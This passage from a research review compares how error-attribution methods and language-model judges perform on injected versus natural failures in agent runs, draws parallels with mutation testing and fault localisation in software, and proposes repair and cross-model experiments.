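GPT-4.1 and the word classifier tie with 82 correct answers each, but they are both right on only 36 failures. The classifier is right on 19 more of the injected failures and 19 fewer of the natural ones. The tie therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of failures, 66.3% of which are injected. The mix also determines first place, because the probe leads DeepSeek V4 Pro only if injected failures make up more than 63% of the total. That threshold is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 38% to 92%.

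The two trained classifiers and DeepSeek V4 Pro do best on the injected failures, but both classifiers come last on the natural ones. The four language models differ by up to 37 points on the injected failures. On the natural failures, they get between 28 and 32 of 55 right, which is too close to rank them.

The injected and natural failures also come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that injected errors are a poor guide to natural ones. All the coding failures are injected, while most of the natural failures come from general agent tasks. Xu and Gao repeated the comparison on the 68 agent failures alone. The word classifier's advantage on injected errors shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the probe's from 46.9 to 8.5. With so few runs, neither remaining difference is statistically clear. The spread among the language models on injected failures also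 fell, to about 9 points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scores low on injected errors largely because it does badly on AFTraj's coding and mathematics tasks.

The type of task therefore explains much of the contrast. To examine the rest, Xu and Gao took 468 agent failures from the larger AFTraj collection and trained separate classifiers for injected and natural errors. They compared a classifier based on a turn's words with one based mainly on its role, position and length.

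| Classifier sees | Injected (148) | Natural (320) |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the turn | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Its role, position and length | 44.6% | 63.1% |

Wording helped locate injected errors but not natural ones. This agrees with the results on Who&When Pro, and here the type of task can't explain the difference. Injected errors in agent runs seem to have recognisable wording, and a method that learns it will do worse on natural failures than on injected ones. The evidence against using injected errors to compare general language models is much weaker.

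There is also some evidence that good results carry over between natural and injected failures. *ReCast*, which trains a small model on a language model's internal activity, reports the highest accuracy among the methods compared on four benchmarks, including Who&When, which contains natural failures, and Who&When Pro, which contains injected ones. But the fact that one method leads on both is little evidence of how the other methods would rank.

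### Failures without a decisive step

Natural failures are also hard to label, because many may contain no single step that ruined the run. Naagarajan and Streif studied this on τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. Success depends on the final state of a database, so researchers can reconstruct the state after any step exactly.

They cut each failed run off after every step and applied the correct database changes from there. If those changes could produce the right final state, the goal was still reachable. A run has a verified decisive step if the goal is reachable before one of the agent's actions and unreachable after it, for example because the agent made a change that the correct actions can't undo.

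Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%) had such a step. In the other 530, the goal was still reachable when the agent stopped. In one typical run of four harmless steps, the agent looked up a customer's details and then handed the case to a human without making the change the customer wanted.

The share of failures with a verified step varies widely.

| Benchmark and task | Agent | Failed runs | With a verified step |
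|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Mistral-24B | 30 | 0% |
| τ-bench, airline | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| τ-bench, shop | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| τ²-bench, shop | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, telecoms | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |

The share of failures that count as impossible to rescue also depends on the definition. On SWE-bench, Naagarajan and Streif applied the known correct repair after each step and ran the tests. By this measure, 7.6% of failures became impossible to rescue at some step. When they checked only whether the repair could still be inserted into the altered code, the figure was 52.4%.

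Interacting errors do not explain the missing steps. The previous section showed that an overdetermined failure has no step whose correction alone would prevent it, but this test looks for the step at which the goal becomes unreachable. If an agent makes two harmful changes and either would put the goal out of reach, the test marks the first. If the two changes do harm only in combination, it marks the second. Whenever the goal is reachable at the start and unreachable at the end, it must have become unreachable at some step, however many errors were involved, so a run without a verified step is one in which the goal was still reachable at the end.

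So agents giving up, rather than errors interacting, explains the missing steps. Earlier errors may still explain why an agent gave up. In one run, an agent tried to exchange an item using an invented order number instead of looking up the order. It received an error message and stopped soon afterwards. No step counts as decisive because the database was unharmed, but using the real order number might have led to success. The 11.1% is therefore the share of failures with a point of no return. The share in which correcting a single step would have led to success could be much higher. Naagarajan and Streif did not measure how often errors interact.

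For runs without a verified step, the collection labels the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. A rule that always names the last step is right in 67–96% of runs in three of the five groups tested. This advantage disappears when only failures with a verified step count. The best such rule then scores 44.2%, compared with 42.5% for random guessing, although only 38 runs were available for this check.

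Judges can also lose points when the prompt doesn't explain the labeling convention. As a judge, Mistral-Small-24B matched 41% of the labels in one group of airline runs. With an added sentence explaining that giving up counts as the decisive step, the same model matched 85%. Always naming the last step was still slightly better, at 88%.

### When experts name different steps

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who label natural failures face a similar difficulty. Several steps may reasonably be blamed for a failure, depending on how the labeler thinks the task should have been done. Suppose a team of agents starts writing code to answer a question that it could have looked up. One labeler blames the decision to write code, while another finds that approach acceptable and blames a later step.

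The MP-Bench benchmark has 289 runs from 121 teams of agents, which worked on research questions and web tasks. Its three annotators had professional experience of AI systems and were hired after interviews and a trial on sample runs. Each annotator worked alone and judged every step of a run, recording whether it contributed to the failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead.

For each failure, In and colleagues ranked the steps by the share of annotators who had marked them, rather than reducing these judgements to a single answer. In their example, all three annotators mark step 1 and two mark step 3, so a developer should look at step 1 first. The annotators disagreed about which steps were responsible in up to about 60% of cases.

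In and colleagues had models analyse each run several times. The answers varied between attempts and covered the range of steps that the experts had marked, and the models' reasons largely agreed with the experts'. The researchers conclude that models are better at attribution than Who&When suggests. Step-level scores on that benchmark had looked close to guessing, which they attribute to its assumption that each failure has exactly one cause.

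A single label can make a judge look worse than it is. If three experts each name a different step for good reasons, a judge who agrees with one of them at random will match the official label only a third of the time. But accepting more answers also helps a judge who is guessing. In a run of ten steps, a random guess has a 10% chance of hitting one labelled step and a 30% chance of hitting one of three. Higher agreement is therefore evidence of skill only to the extent that it exceeds what guessing would achieve under the same labels.

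The single-cause assumption also cannot explain all the low scores on Who&When. RAFFLES reached 52% on the shorter runs with the same labels, about twice the original best result, so some of the early failures must have come from the models or the methods.

Experts may also disagree for several reasons. They may prefer different strategies, as in the example with code, one may have overlooked a mistake that the others saw, or they may have found errors that interact. When a failure needs two errors, analysts who each name a different one are both right. MP-Bench allows several steps to be marked, which makes it more suitable than Who&When for studying such runs, but the ranking doesn't distinguish these cases. If all three annotators mark two steps, a developer still doesn't know whether repairing one is enough.

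### Scoring a diagnosis by what it repairs

Another way to avoid disputed labels is to test the diagnosis. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, give a model the full record of a failed run and tell it that the run failed, but not why. The model must choose one step and a single replacement for the agent's action there. A program replays the run with the new action, and the original agent then continues without further help.

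Agents sometimes succeed on a second try even without a correction. To control for this, Canale and Soulis use a placebo, in which they restore the run to the same point but repeat the agent's original action. They continue the run five times in each condition.

Causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five attempts with the new action and in one of five with the placebo, the diagnosis scores +60 points. The scoring uses no human labels or language-model judge, and any step that leads to a rescue counts, even if it was not the earliest cause.

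The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulation of an online retailer's back office, where agents pay refunds, apply product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain deliberate traps. In a refund task, for example, the agent must get the amount right to the cent, and may have to find a memo that changes the promised delivery dates, subtract earlier refunds and ignore a false claim by the customer.

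The failures are natural. Small models attempted the tasks, and Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the same model failed at least two of three fresh attempts. They then restarted each run five times from an early point and dropped it if the agent succeeded more than once. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. The agents succeeded in only 3.5% of these restarts, so the placebo had few lucky successes to control for.

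Grok 4.7 achieved the highest causal repair of the 13 models, at +51.3 points. But the models can't be ranked with any confidence, because none of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, which lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's score by 15.2 points.

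When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to always choose the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points. Their method also avoids the problem of recognisable wording, because a model gets no credit for spotting the faulty step unless the replacement helps.

### Why one action may not be enough

A test that replaces a single action cannot properly credit a model for diagnosing a failure that needs two repairs. Suppose an agent in the refund task misses the memo about delivery dates and also forgets to subtract an earlier refund. Either mistake alone makes the amount wrong. A model that identifies both can still replace only one action, for example with one that opens the memo. It can't add a note to the agent about the other mistake, because the program removes free text from the action before carrying it out.

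The agent then has to avoid the second mistake by itself. If it repeats that mistake 90% of the time, 10% of runs succeed, and the diagnosis scores about +10 points. If the memo had been the only problem, the same action could have scored close to +100. A model that noticed both mistakes gets the same score as one that noticed only the memo. Selecting failures that agents make repeatedly makes this worse, because an agent that makes a mistake every time will probably make it again after a restart.

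When a failure happens only because two errors occurred together, the test works as intended, since repairing either error is enough. A repair that bypasses several errors at once can also pass. If the task requires only one refund, a model can replace the agent's wrong payment with the correct amount, however many mistakes led to it. A successful rescue therefore does not prove that the run contained only one error. A recall is different because it can affect many orders that each need their own action.

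Five of the 62 failures (8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 18%) were not repaired by any model. These are the best candidates for failures that need two repairs, but a single action might have worked if any of the models had proposed it, or the agent may have been too weak to finish the task even after good advice. Letting models replace two actions in these five runs would help distinguish these explanations.

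## Seeded and real faults in software testing

Software engineers have deliberately put small faults, called seeded faults, into programs since the 1970s, and they too had to ask whether the results apply to mistakes people really make. Unlike researchers on language models, they have compared seeded faults with hundreds of real ones. They found that seeded faults predict fairly well which tests will detect real faults, but predict poorly which methods will locate them.

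### Mutation testing

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Nobody knows all the faults in a program, so nobody can directly measure what share a set of tests would catch. Mutation testing provides a substitute. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus turned into a minus or a deleted statement. The tests detect a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants they detect.

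The course notes *Lecture 2* use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a and b. It returns a if a < b, and otherwise returns b.

| Mutant | Test with a = 1, b = 2 | Test with a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a < b becomes a > b | Detected | Detected |
| The function always returns b | Detected | Not detected |
| a < b becomes a ≤ b | Not detected | Not detected |

No input can reveal the last mutant, because it differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then returning either one is correct. Such mutants lower the score although they contain no fault.

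### The coupling effect

Mutants are very simple faults, and using them to stand in for complicated ones rests on two assumptions. The first is that programmers are competent, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, take to mean that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. The second is the coupling effect, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) described in *Hints on Test Data Selection*: tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too.

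Jeff Offutt tested the coupling effect in 1992 by combining mutants. *The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2017) reports that tests that detected the single changes also detected up to 99% of mutants with two changes and 99% of a sample with three. But combined mutants are still artificial, and Offutt distinguished this result from the broader claim about complex faults in general.

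Gopinath and colleagues studied a version of the claim that deals with masking. They asked how likely it is that a test that detects a fault in isolation still detects it when a second fault is present. Suppose a program has two parts that run in sequence, each with a fault. The first fault passes a wrong value to the second part. The second fault masks the first only if the faulty second part turns that wrong value into the correct program's output. If the faulty second part is equally likely to produce any of n possible outputs, the probability of masking is 1/n.

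This simple result suggests that the chance of cancellation depends on the number of possible answers. A second error would hide the first in 0.1% of cases with 1,000 possible answers, 25% with four multiple-choice options, and 50% with a yes-or-no answer. These figures treat mistakes as random draws, but some mistakes are more likely than others. In the tank problem, someone who adds 20 litres instead of 30 has probably misread a digit, a far more likely slip than most of the alternatives.

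Gopinath and colleagues therefore also tested real code. They took past changes to 25 open-source Java projects, reversed them one at a time in the current version, and kept the reversals that made a test fail. They then combined random pairs of these reversals to make 1,126 programs with two faults each. More than 99% of the tests that had detected either fault alone also detected the pair.

This is strong evidence that masking is rare between two faults picked at random from a project. But many such faults probably lie in unrelated parts of the code, so most pairs may coexist without interacting, like the errors in MedPRMBench's composites. The steps of a reasoning chain usually depend on each other much more closely.

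The 1/n argument also assumes that the two faults can be separated into different parts of the program. Gopinath and colleagues give the counterexample of a function that should swap two values, turning (x, y) into (y, x). One fault gives (x, x), another gives (y, y), and both together give (x, y), leaving the values unchanged. They treat such a combination as a new fault, because its behaviour can't be derived from that of its parts.

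### Detection of real faults

The early comparisons with real faults were small. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, concluded that mutants resemble real faults, while hand-seeded faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. All the real faults came from one program of about 6,000 lines, and a replication with a different tool found only a weak correlation on that program.

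Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs totalling 321,000 lines of code. They also generated 230,000 mutants of the same programs.

When developers fix a fault, they usually add a test that exposes it. If mutants resemble real faults, this new test should also detect some mutants that the older tests missed. In the study by Just and colleagues, it did so for 73% of the faults. They reviewed the other 95 by hand and found that better rules for making mutants would have covered 32 of them. They found no obvious rule for the remaining 63, including 37 where the algorithm itself was wrong and the developers had to change or rewrite it.

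Four of the 63 faults depended on context. For example, a programmer forgot in one place to call a function that handles missing data. A mutation tool can break that function, but other tests already detect that, so the mutant does not represent the forgotten call. Wu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the errors their multiplication models missed, although it accounts for only a few of the software faults.

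A new test may also detect more mutants because it runs more of the program. Just and colleagues found that tests that ran additional statements detected additional mutants in 94% of cases, compared with 59% for tests that did not. Running more code therefore explains only part of the effect.

In a second experiment, they used 35,141 automatically generated test suites (sets of tests). For 194 of the real faults, some suites detected the fault and others missed it. For 182 of these, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites ran.

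Mutants are therefore useful for deciding which of two test suites detects faults better. A suite with a mutation score of 80% won't necessarily catch 80% of real faults, and Just and colleagues explicitly avoided interpreting the absolute scores. They also isolated each real fault, so the experiment varied the origin of the faults but not how many were present at once.

### Localisation of real faults

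A failing test shows that a program is faulty, but not where the fault is. Fault localisation methods rank the program's statements from most to least suspicious. Spectrum-based methods compare the statements that failing tests run with those that passing tests run. Mutation-based methods change a statement and check whether the test results change. Replay similarly changes a step in an agent's run and checks whether the result changes.

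Researchers had compared these methods almost entirely on artificial faults. For this reason, Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and Le Traon (2016) questioned the practical value of mutation-based methods in *Assessing and Comparing Mutation-based Fault Localization Techniques*. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, then retested ten published claims that one method is better than another, using 2,995 artificial faults and 310 real ones, mostly from the collection that Just and colleagues had built.

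Seven of the ten claims were confirmed on artificial faults, but none were confirmed on real faults, where four comparisons gave the opposite result and six showed no significant difference. The table gives the average position of the first faulty statement in each method's ranking, as a percentage of the program's statements, so lower figures are better.

| Method | Type | Artificial faults | Rank | Real faults | Rank |
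|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | Mutation | 4.32% | 1 | 7.53% | 6 |
| Op2 | Spectrum | 5.03% | 2 | 4.76% | 5 |
| DStar | Spectrum | 5.10% | 3 | 4.04% | 1 |
| Ochiai | Spectrum | 5.14% | 4 | 4.05% | 2 |
| Barinel | Spectrum | 5.62% | 5 | 4.16% | 3 |
| Tarantula | Spectrum | 5.69% | 6 | 4.29% | 4 |
| MUSE | Mutation | 7.81% | 7 | 20.61% | 7 |

The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.11, compared with 0.85 for the nine process reward models on PRMBench and ProcessBench. Seven methods are too few for a precise estimate. The low figure comes entirely from Metallaxis and Op2, because the other five methods are in the same order on both kinds of fault.

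Pearson and colleagues put each artificial fault into a statement that developers had changed to fix a real one, so location can't explain the change. The artificial and real faults differed in kind. MUSE looks for statements where a change makes failing tests pass. This works well when the fault is a plus turned into a minus, because the tool can turn it back, but almost no real fault can be undone by a single change of this sort. Developers had to alter several statements in 76% of real fixes, and 30% of the fixes consisted of adding missing code. Who&When Pro has the same bias as the artificial faults, since restoring one action always makes the run succeed.

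Metallaxis lost its lead for a different reason. About 10% of real faults involve statements that the mutation tool cannot change, and the method puts these at the bottom of its ranking. Artificial faults never occur in such statements, because the same tool made them. A few very bad results therefore worsened its average for real faults. For 39% of real faults, both Metallaxis and DStar rank a faulty statement in the top ten, so they are equally useful to a programmer who reads only those ten.

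Detection results carried over from seeded to real faults much better than localisation results did, on largely the same programs. This may be partly because a test can detect a fault through any wrong output, while a localisation method depends on what the fault looks like and how it can be repaired. But the two studies' comparisons also differed. The generated test suites varied widely in quality, whereas most of the localisation methods performed so similarly that small effects could change their ranking.

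### Several faults at once

Large programs almost always contain several faults. Pearson and colleagues could ignore this because the failing tests for each case in their collection reveal only one fault. When failing tests reveal two faults, a localisation method can go wrong even if neither fault masks the other.

A small example with the Ochiai formula shows how. The suspicion score of a statement is

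f / √(F × (f + p))

where F is the number of failing tests, and f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the statement. Suppose a program has seven tests. All of them run a correct start-up statement. Two tests run the statement with fault A, and two others run the statement with fault B.

| Statement | Score with only fault A | Score with both faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty statement A | 2/√(2 × 2) = 1.00 | 2/√(4 × 2) = 0.71 |
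| Faulty statement B | – | 2/√(4 × 2) = 0.71 |
| Correct start-up statement | 2/√(2 × 7) = 0.53 | 4/√(4 × 7) = 0.76 |

When fault A is the only fault, the faulty statement ranks first. When fault B is added, the correct start-up statement ranks above both faults because it is the only statement that every failing test runs. Every test that detected A still fails, so detection is as good as before.

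B's score returns to 1 when the two tests that fail because of A are set aside. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) describes a method that repeatedly reduces the set of tests. In an evaluation that included real faults, the method cut the effort wasted on correct code by 30–90% compared with the best single formula. These gains suggest that ordinary rankings lose a lot of accuracy when several faults are present, although some of the improvement may have other causes.

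### How far the comparison reaches

A test suite runs a program and compares the output with a supplied answer, whereas a critic reads a reasoning chain and usually has to work out what is right. The critic's nearest equivalent in software is a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Pearson and colleagues cite a 2009 comparison in which five such tools had an average accuracy of 46% on synthetic bugs and 20% on real ones. Detection may therefore carry over less well from synthetic bugs to real ones when a checker reads code instead of running tests, although CriticGPT's results on inserted and natural bugs show that the gap depends on how people choose the bugs.

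These experiments also have no equivalent of a model checking its own error. A test suite didn't produce the fault, so it can't repeat the reasoning that led to it. The people who write tests can share a programmer's misunderstanding, but in the study by Just and colleagues, developers already knew about the fault when they wrote the tests that detected it.

Engineers can run the same program on many inputs, which exposes faults that cancel each other out on one input. Suppose a program for the tank problem always subtracts 50 litres instead of 25%, and always adds 20 litres instead of 30. For a tank with 240 litres, it correctly gives 210 before the water is shared out. For one with 400 litres, it gives 370 instead of 330, and the test fails. A reasoning chain deals with only one tank, so its checker has no second input to try.

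## Experiments that would settle the question

Published experiments have each varied some of the factors that differ between single-error tests and real use. Wu and colleagues varied the source of the errors, Tsui varied who appeared to have written them, and Guan and colleagues varied how many there were. Nobody seems to have varied each of these separately in the same reasoning chains, or checked across many models whether a model's score on single errors predicts how many of its own interacting errors it finds.

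Two proposed studies could fill these gaps, and many of their parts come from published work. A repair study would correct the errors in a model's faulty reasoning chains one at a time to find out which difference matters. A cross-model study would test whether the scores predict anything.

### Repairing a chain one error at a time

The repair study starts with failed chains that a model wrote itself and in which annotators have found at least two root errors. Suppose a model solving the tank problem takes 25% of 240 to be 50 (error A) and then adds 40 litres instead of 30 (error C). The same model then checks four versions of the chain.

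| Version | After the loss | After the refill | Each share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain, with A and C | 240 − 50 = 190 | 190 + 40 = 230 | 230 ÷ 6 = 38.3 |
| A repaired, C kept | 240 − 60 = 180 | 180 + 40 = 220 | 220 ÷ 6 = 36.7 |
| Matched injection | 240 − 60 = 180 | 180 + 20 = 200 | 200 ÷ 6 = 33.3 |
| Random injection | 240 − 60 = 180 | 180 + 30 = 210 | 210 ÷ 6 = 45 |

The random injection is the usual benchmark case. The matched injection puts a different wrong number at the step where the model itself went wrong. If models find fewer matched injections than random ones, that is because they err at steps that are hard to check. If they find C less often than the matched injection, that is because C is their own mistake. If they find C less often in the full chain than after the repair, A is making C harder to find.

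As a hypothetical example, detection rates might be 90% for random injections, 75% for matched ones, 65% for C alone and 50% for C in the full chain. Of the 40-point drop, 15 points would come from the error's place, 10 from its origin and 15 from the presence of another error. Comparing only the benchmark with the full chain would show the drop but not its causes.

The matched injection should resemble the original error in type and size. One way to do this is to have a program replace numbers with near misses, for example by swapping two digits, as *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) did with 720 correct solutions. Because no language model writes the edits, they contain no telltale phrases. The simple classifier that Xu and Gao trained on single steps could then test whether the edits leave other traces.

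The checker has to list every root error, since one that stops at A would miss C even if it could detect it. It also shouldn't be told beforehand that the answer is wrong. In *MemDoctor* (2026), which traces wrong answers to errors in a model's memory of a dialogue, the model judged about a third of failures correct when it had no feedback. Once told that its answers were wrong, it at first mostly attributed the failures to the answering step. The step that writes to memory became its most common diagnosis only in the fifth round.

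Each version should run with reasoning on and off, because reasoning may help with one kind of error and not the other. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) measured how often a wrong message from another model made a model abandon a correct answer. With injected conflicts, reasoning before answering cut the rate from 45% to 9% for a DeepSeek model. With natural errors, it made almost no difference for three of the four models and raised GPT-5.4's rate from 15% to 32%.

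### What a repair changes besides the error

Correcting A forces changes later in the chain. If step 1 now gives 180 litres, step 2 can't still start from 190 without contradicting it. So the full and repaired chains differ in the wording of step 2 as well as in whether they contain A, and the new wording could make C easier or harder to spot.

A sham repair can control for this. It replaces the wrong 50 with another wrong number, say 45, and updates the later steps to match, so step 2 becomes 195 + 40 = 235. If the model finds C more often after the real repair than after the sham one, rewriting alone can't explain the difference. *MemDoctor* uses a similar safeguard. For most injected errors, it counts the error as the cause of a wrong answer only if a control edit leaves the answer correct.

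In arithmetic, a program can update the later steps. In most longer chains, though, the model would have to continue from the repaired step, and it may not make error C again. If C recurs in one continuation out of five, each usable chain takes about five attempts. The usable chains also overrepresent errors that the model tends to repeat, and these may be harder to detect.

The repaired step should come from the model being tested. *Thought Branches* (2025) changed sentences in models' reasoning about whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Models often ignored or quickly overwrote sentences written by people or other models, while sentences resampled from the same model at the same point fitted in better and had larger effects. This suggests that the repair study should restart the model just before error A and keep a correct step from one of the new attempts.

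### Varying the author and the links between errors

Each version of the chain should appear in three settings: in the turn the model is still writing, in a new conversation as the model's own work, and in a new conversation as a user's work. The first two settings differ in where the chain appears, and the last two differ only in its stated author. The text has to be identical in all three. Chen and colleagues, who put the same wrong claim under different labels, checked this by comparing digital fingerprints of the text and discarding any trial in which they didn't match.

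A repaired chain is not entirely the model's own writing. This matters because Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged code they had written themselves, although in some settings a bias also appeared with text they hadn't written. The study could therefore also use unedited chains. If the model attempts the tank problem many times, some attempts may contain C without A, which would provide natural single-error chains from the same model on the same problem.

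When the reasoning chain is in the model's own turn, the model may continue without commenting on the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts continuations into three groups: the model follows the error, corrects it explicitly, or continues with correct reasoning as if the error weren't there. Only an explicit correction is clear evidence of detection.

To test dependence, the study would compare pairs of errors in which the later step uses the earlier result with pairs in separate parts of a solution. This comparison needs the sham repair as a control. Repairing an error forces later steps to change only if they use its result, so without the control, an effect of rewriting those steps could be mistaken for an effect of dependence.

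One error can also make another more likely. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested for this in long additions with exactly 15 carries of a certain difficult kind. It compared the actual position of the first error with the position predicted if each of those carries had the same chance of going wrong. The two matched for some models. Chains from those models would provide several natural errors that seem to occur independently, which could be compared with errors that trigger one another.

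### Labelling several errors in one chain

Most existing labels stop at the first error, so both studies need new ones. Annotators could read one step at a time with the later steps hidden, as reviewers of physics solutions do in one part of *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). After marking an error, they would treat its result as given when judging the next step, which applies the definition of a root error directly.

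It is uncertain how well annotators would agree. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.82 in *GRACE* (2026), where annotators judged whether each step was faithful to a source text. In *CodeTracer* (2026), it was 0.73 for the critical step in coding agents' runs, but the annotators were the paper's own authors. Agreement was much lower in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), where a person and Claude Opus 5.5 looked for the first mistake in 30 failed coding runs under the same rules and gave the same answer in 15.

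Both studies should keep disputed chains, because they may contain many of the interacting errors, and report results with and without them. *GRACE* goes further and builds its test set from chains on which model judges disagreed.

Some tasks need little human labelling. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) generates word problems whose intermediate results are known exactly, and its records mark every step after an injected error as carrying that error forward. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) has models trace code without running it, so researchers can compare each step with the program's true state. In such tasks, a program could also find root errors by checking whether each step is right given the values the model had just written. But these tasks are narrow, so the study would still need some chains labelled by people.

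Replaying a run can show whether a labelled error affected the outcome. Shen and colleagues restarted coding agents from many points in their failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each point. The chance of success didn't drop at 66% of the steps that four model judges had labelled as errors. The judges named the step with the largest drop in only 7 of their 188 answers.

This doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, because a step can be mistaken but harmless. *ReasoningFlow* found that models didn't use most of the wrong steps in their reasoning traces to reach the final answer. Replay should therefore supplement the annotators' labels, not replace them. It also doesn't always identify a single decisive step. In 30 of 47 failures, the agent's chance of success declined over many steps, and in simulated repeats the full procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the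 time.

Both studies also need correct chains, to count false alarms. The two GPT-6 models that Shen and colleagues used as judges reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, while the human annotator did so in only one. Successful runs can contain real errors, so annotators have to check these chains step by step as well.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reasoning chains are faulty, and a checker flags 80% of the faulty chains and 20% of the correct ones. The checker then raises 80 justified alarms and 180 false ones.

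The choice of score can hide this problem. On Aegis, a benchmark where a judge must name all the faulty agents in a team, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a pooled F1 measure, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But blaming everyone identified the exact set of faulty agents in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1. A study of several errors should report how often the checker finds the exact set, along with recall and false alarms.

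### What the repair study would cost

The number of errors needed depends on how small a difference the study has to detect. For two detection rates p and q, measured on separate sets of errors, the usual formula is

errors per arm = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Distinguishing 80% recall from 70% takes about 290 errors per arm (7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01). The factor of 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level.

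Several things change this figure:

- Errors from the same problem tend to be found or missed together. With three errors per problem and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, to about 406.
- Checking the same error in both versions of a chain saves labels. If the model finds 15% of errors only in the repaired chain and 5% only in the full one, about 155 errors are enough.
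- Asking whether a drop is 10 points larger for the model's own text than for a user's takes about 580 errors in each of four groups, if the groups use separate errors.
- Showing that two rates are nearly equal takes more than failing to find a difference. If both are really 75%, ruling out a gap of 5 points takes about 1,300 errors per arm.

Replay requires many continuations because the number of combinations doubles with every suspected error. In a chain with five suspected errors, each can be repaired or left in place, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Running 20 continuations of each combination takes 640 for one chain and 64,000 for 100 chains. With 20 continuations, a success rate near 50% still has a standard error of about 11 points, so only large differences between combinations would be visible.

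The experiment could test only 17 combinations of repairs: none of the five errors, each one alone, each pair, and all five. That would take 340 continuations, close to the average of 331 that Shen and colleagues used per run. Testing only these combinations would reveal most cancellations and joint causes that involve two errors, but could miss some that involve three. Replay also isn't always possible. The team could rebuild only 70 of 94 coding runs exactly, because some programs print different values each time.

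### Testing prediction across models

The cross-model study needs to measure each model's score on a benchmark with single injected errors, its recall on its own chains with several root errors, and its general ability. Most of the work is labelling, because every model makes different mistakes. With 20 models and 100 root errors from each, annotators have to find 2,000 errors. If chains average 2.5 root errors and three people read each one, that takes 2,400 readings, not counting those of correct chains.

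The models should check their chains as they would in use. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) found that a verifier caught fewer errors when it checked a model's reasoning in progress than when it read saved text, partly because the model didn't always restate the claim in a form the verifier could check. For one type of claim, an added detection stage raised recall from 19% to about 94% without making the answers more accurate. The proposed study should therefore also record how many errors the models fix.

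Each model could also check the other models' chains, to separate checking skill from the difficulty of the errors. With 800 faulty chains and 20 models, this takes 16,000 checks but no new labels.

General ability must be measured separately because it could by itself produce a correlation between the single-error score and recall on own errors. If it correlates at 0.8 with each, the two would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even if the benchmark measured nothing else that matters for finding own errors. A correlation of 0.6 would therefore not show that the benchmark adds any information beyond general ability.

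It may be possible to predict a model's score on an error benchmark fairly well without running it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its other scores, with a median error of 4.6 points. A score for detecting single injected errors is useful only if it improves on such a prediction.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026) provide a template in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They tested 23 open models from six families to see whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance on eight tasks, such as reasoning about false beliefs. They controlled for model size, family and scores on unrelated benchmarks. They also fitted a prediction on five families and tested it on the sixth, which is important because models from one family tend to resemble each other.

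Several benchmarks correlated strongly with some of the tasks, but none of these correlations remained statistically significant after the controls. For unseen families, the benchmark scores improved predictions most clearly on two of the eight tasks. Cleaned-up versions of the benchmarks didn't predict performance better than the originals, so making injected errors look more natural might not improve prediction either.

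Twenty models would also leave a wide margin of error. A correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.82, and raising the lower end to 0.4 would take about 56 models. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for models that score counselling dialogues, has the same problem. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with performance in use, compared with 0.63 for an older benchmark, and the paper concludes that PRMB is the more reliable guide. But its significance values imply that it compared only nine models. The interval around 0.70 then runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.93, so the difference between the benchmarks could easily be chance.

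### Deciding in advance what would count

Researchers should fix the criteria before they see any results, because afterwards they could interpret a correlation of 0.6 as support for almost any conclusion. The thresholds below are judgment calls, and a company with much to lose from a missed error might want stricter ones.

| Answer | Result across models |
|---|---|
| It predicts | For unseen model families, the single-error score predicts recall on own errors to within 5 points on average, and general ability alone does clearly worse |
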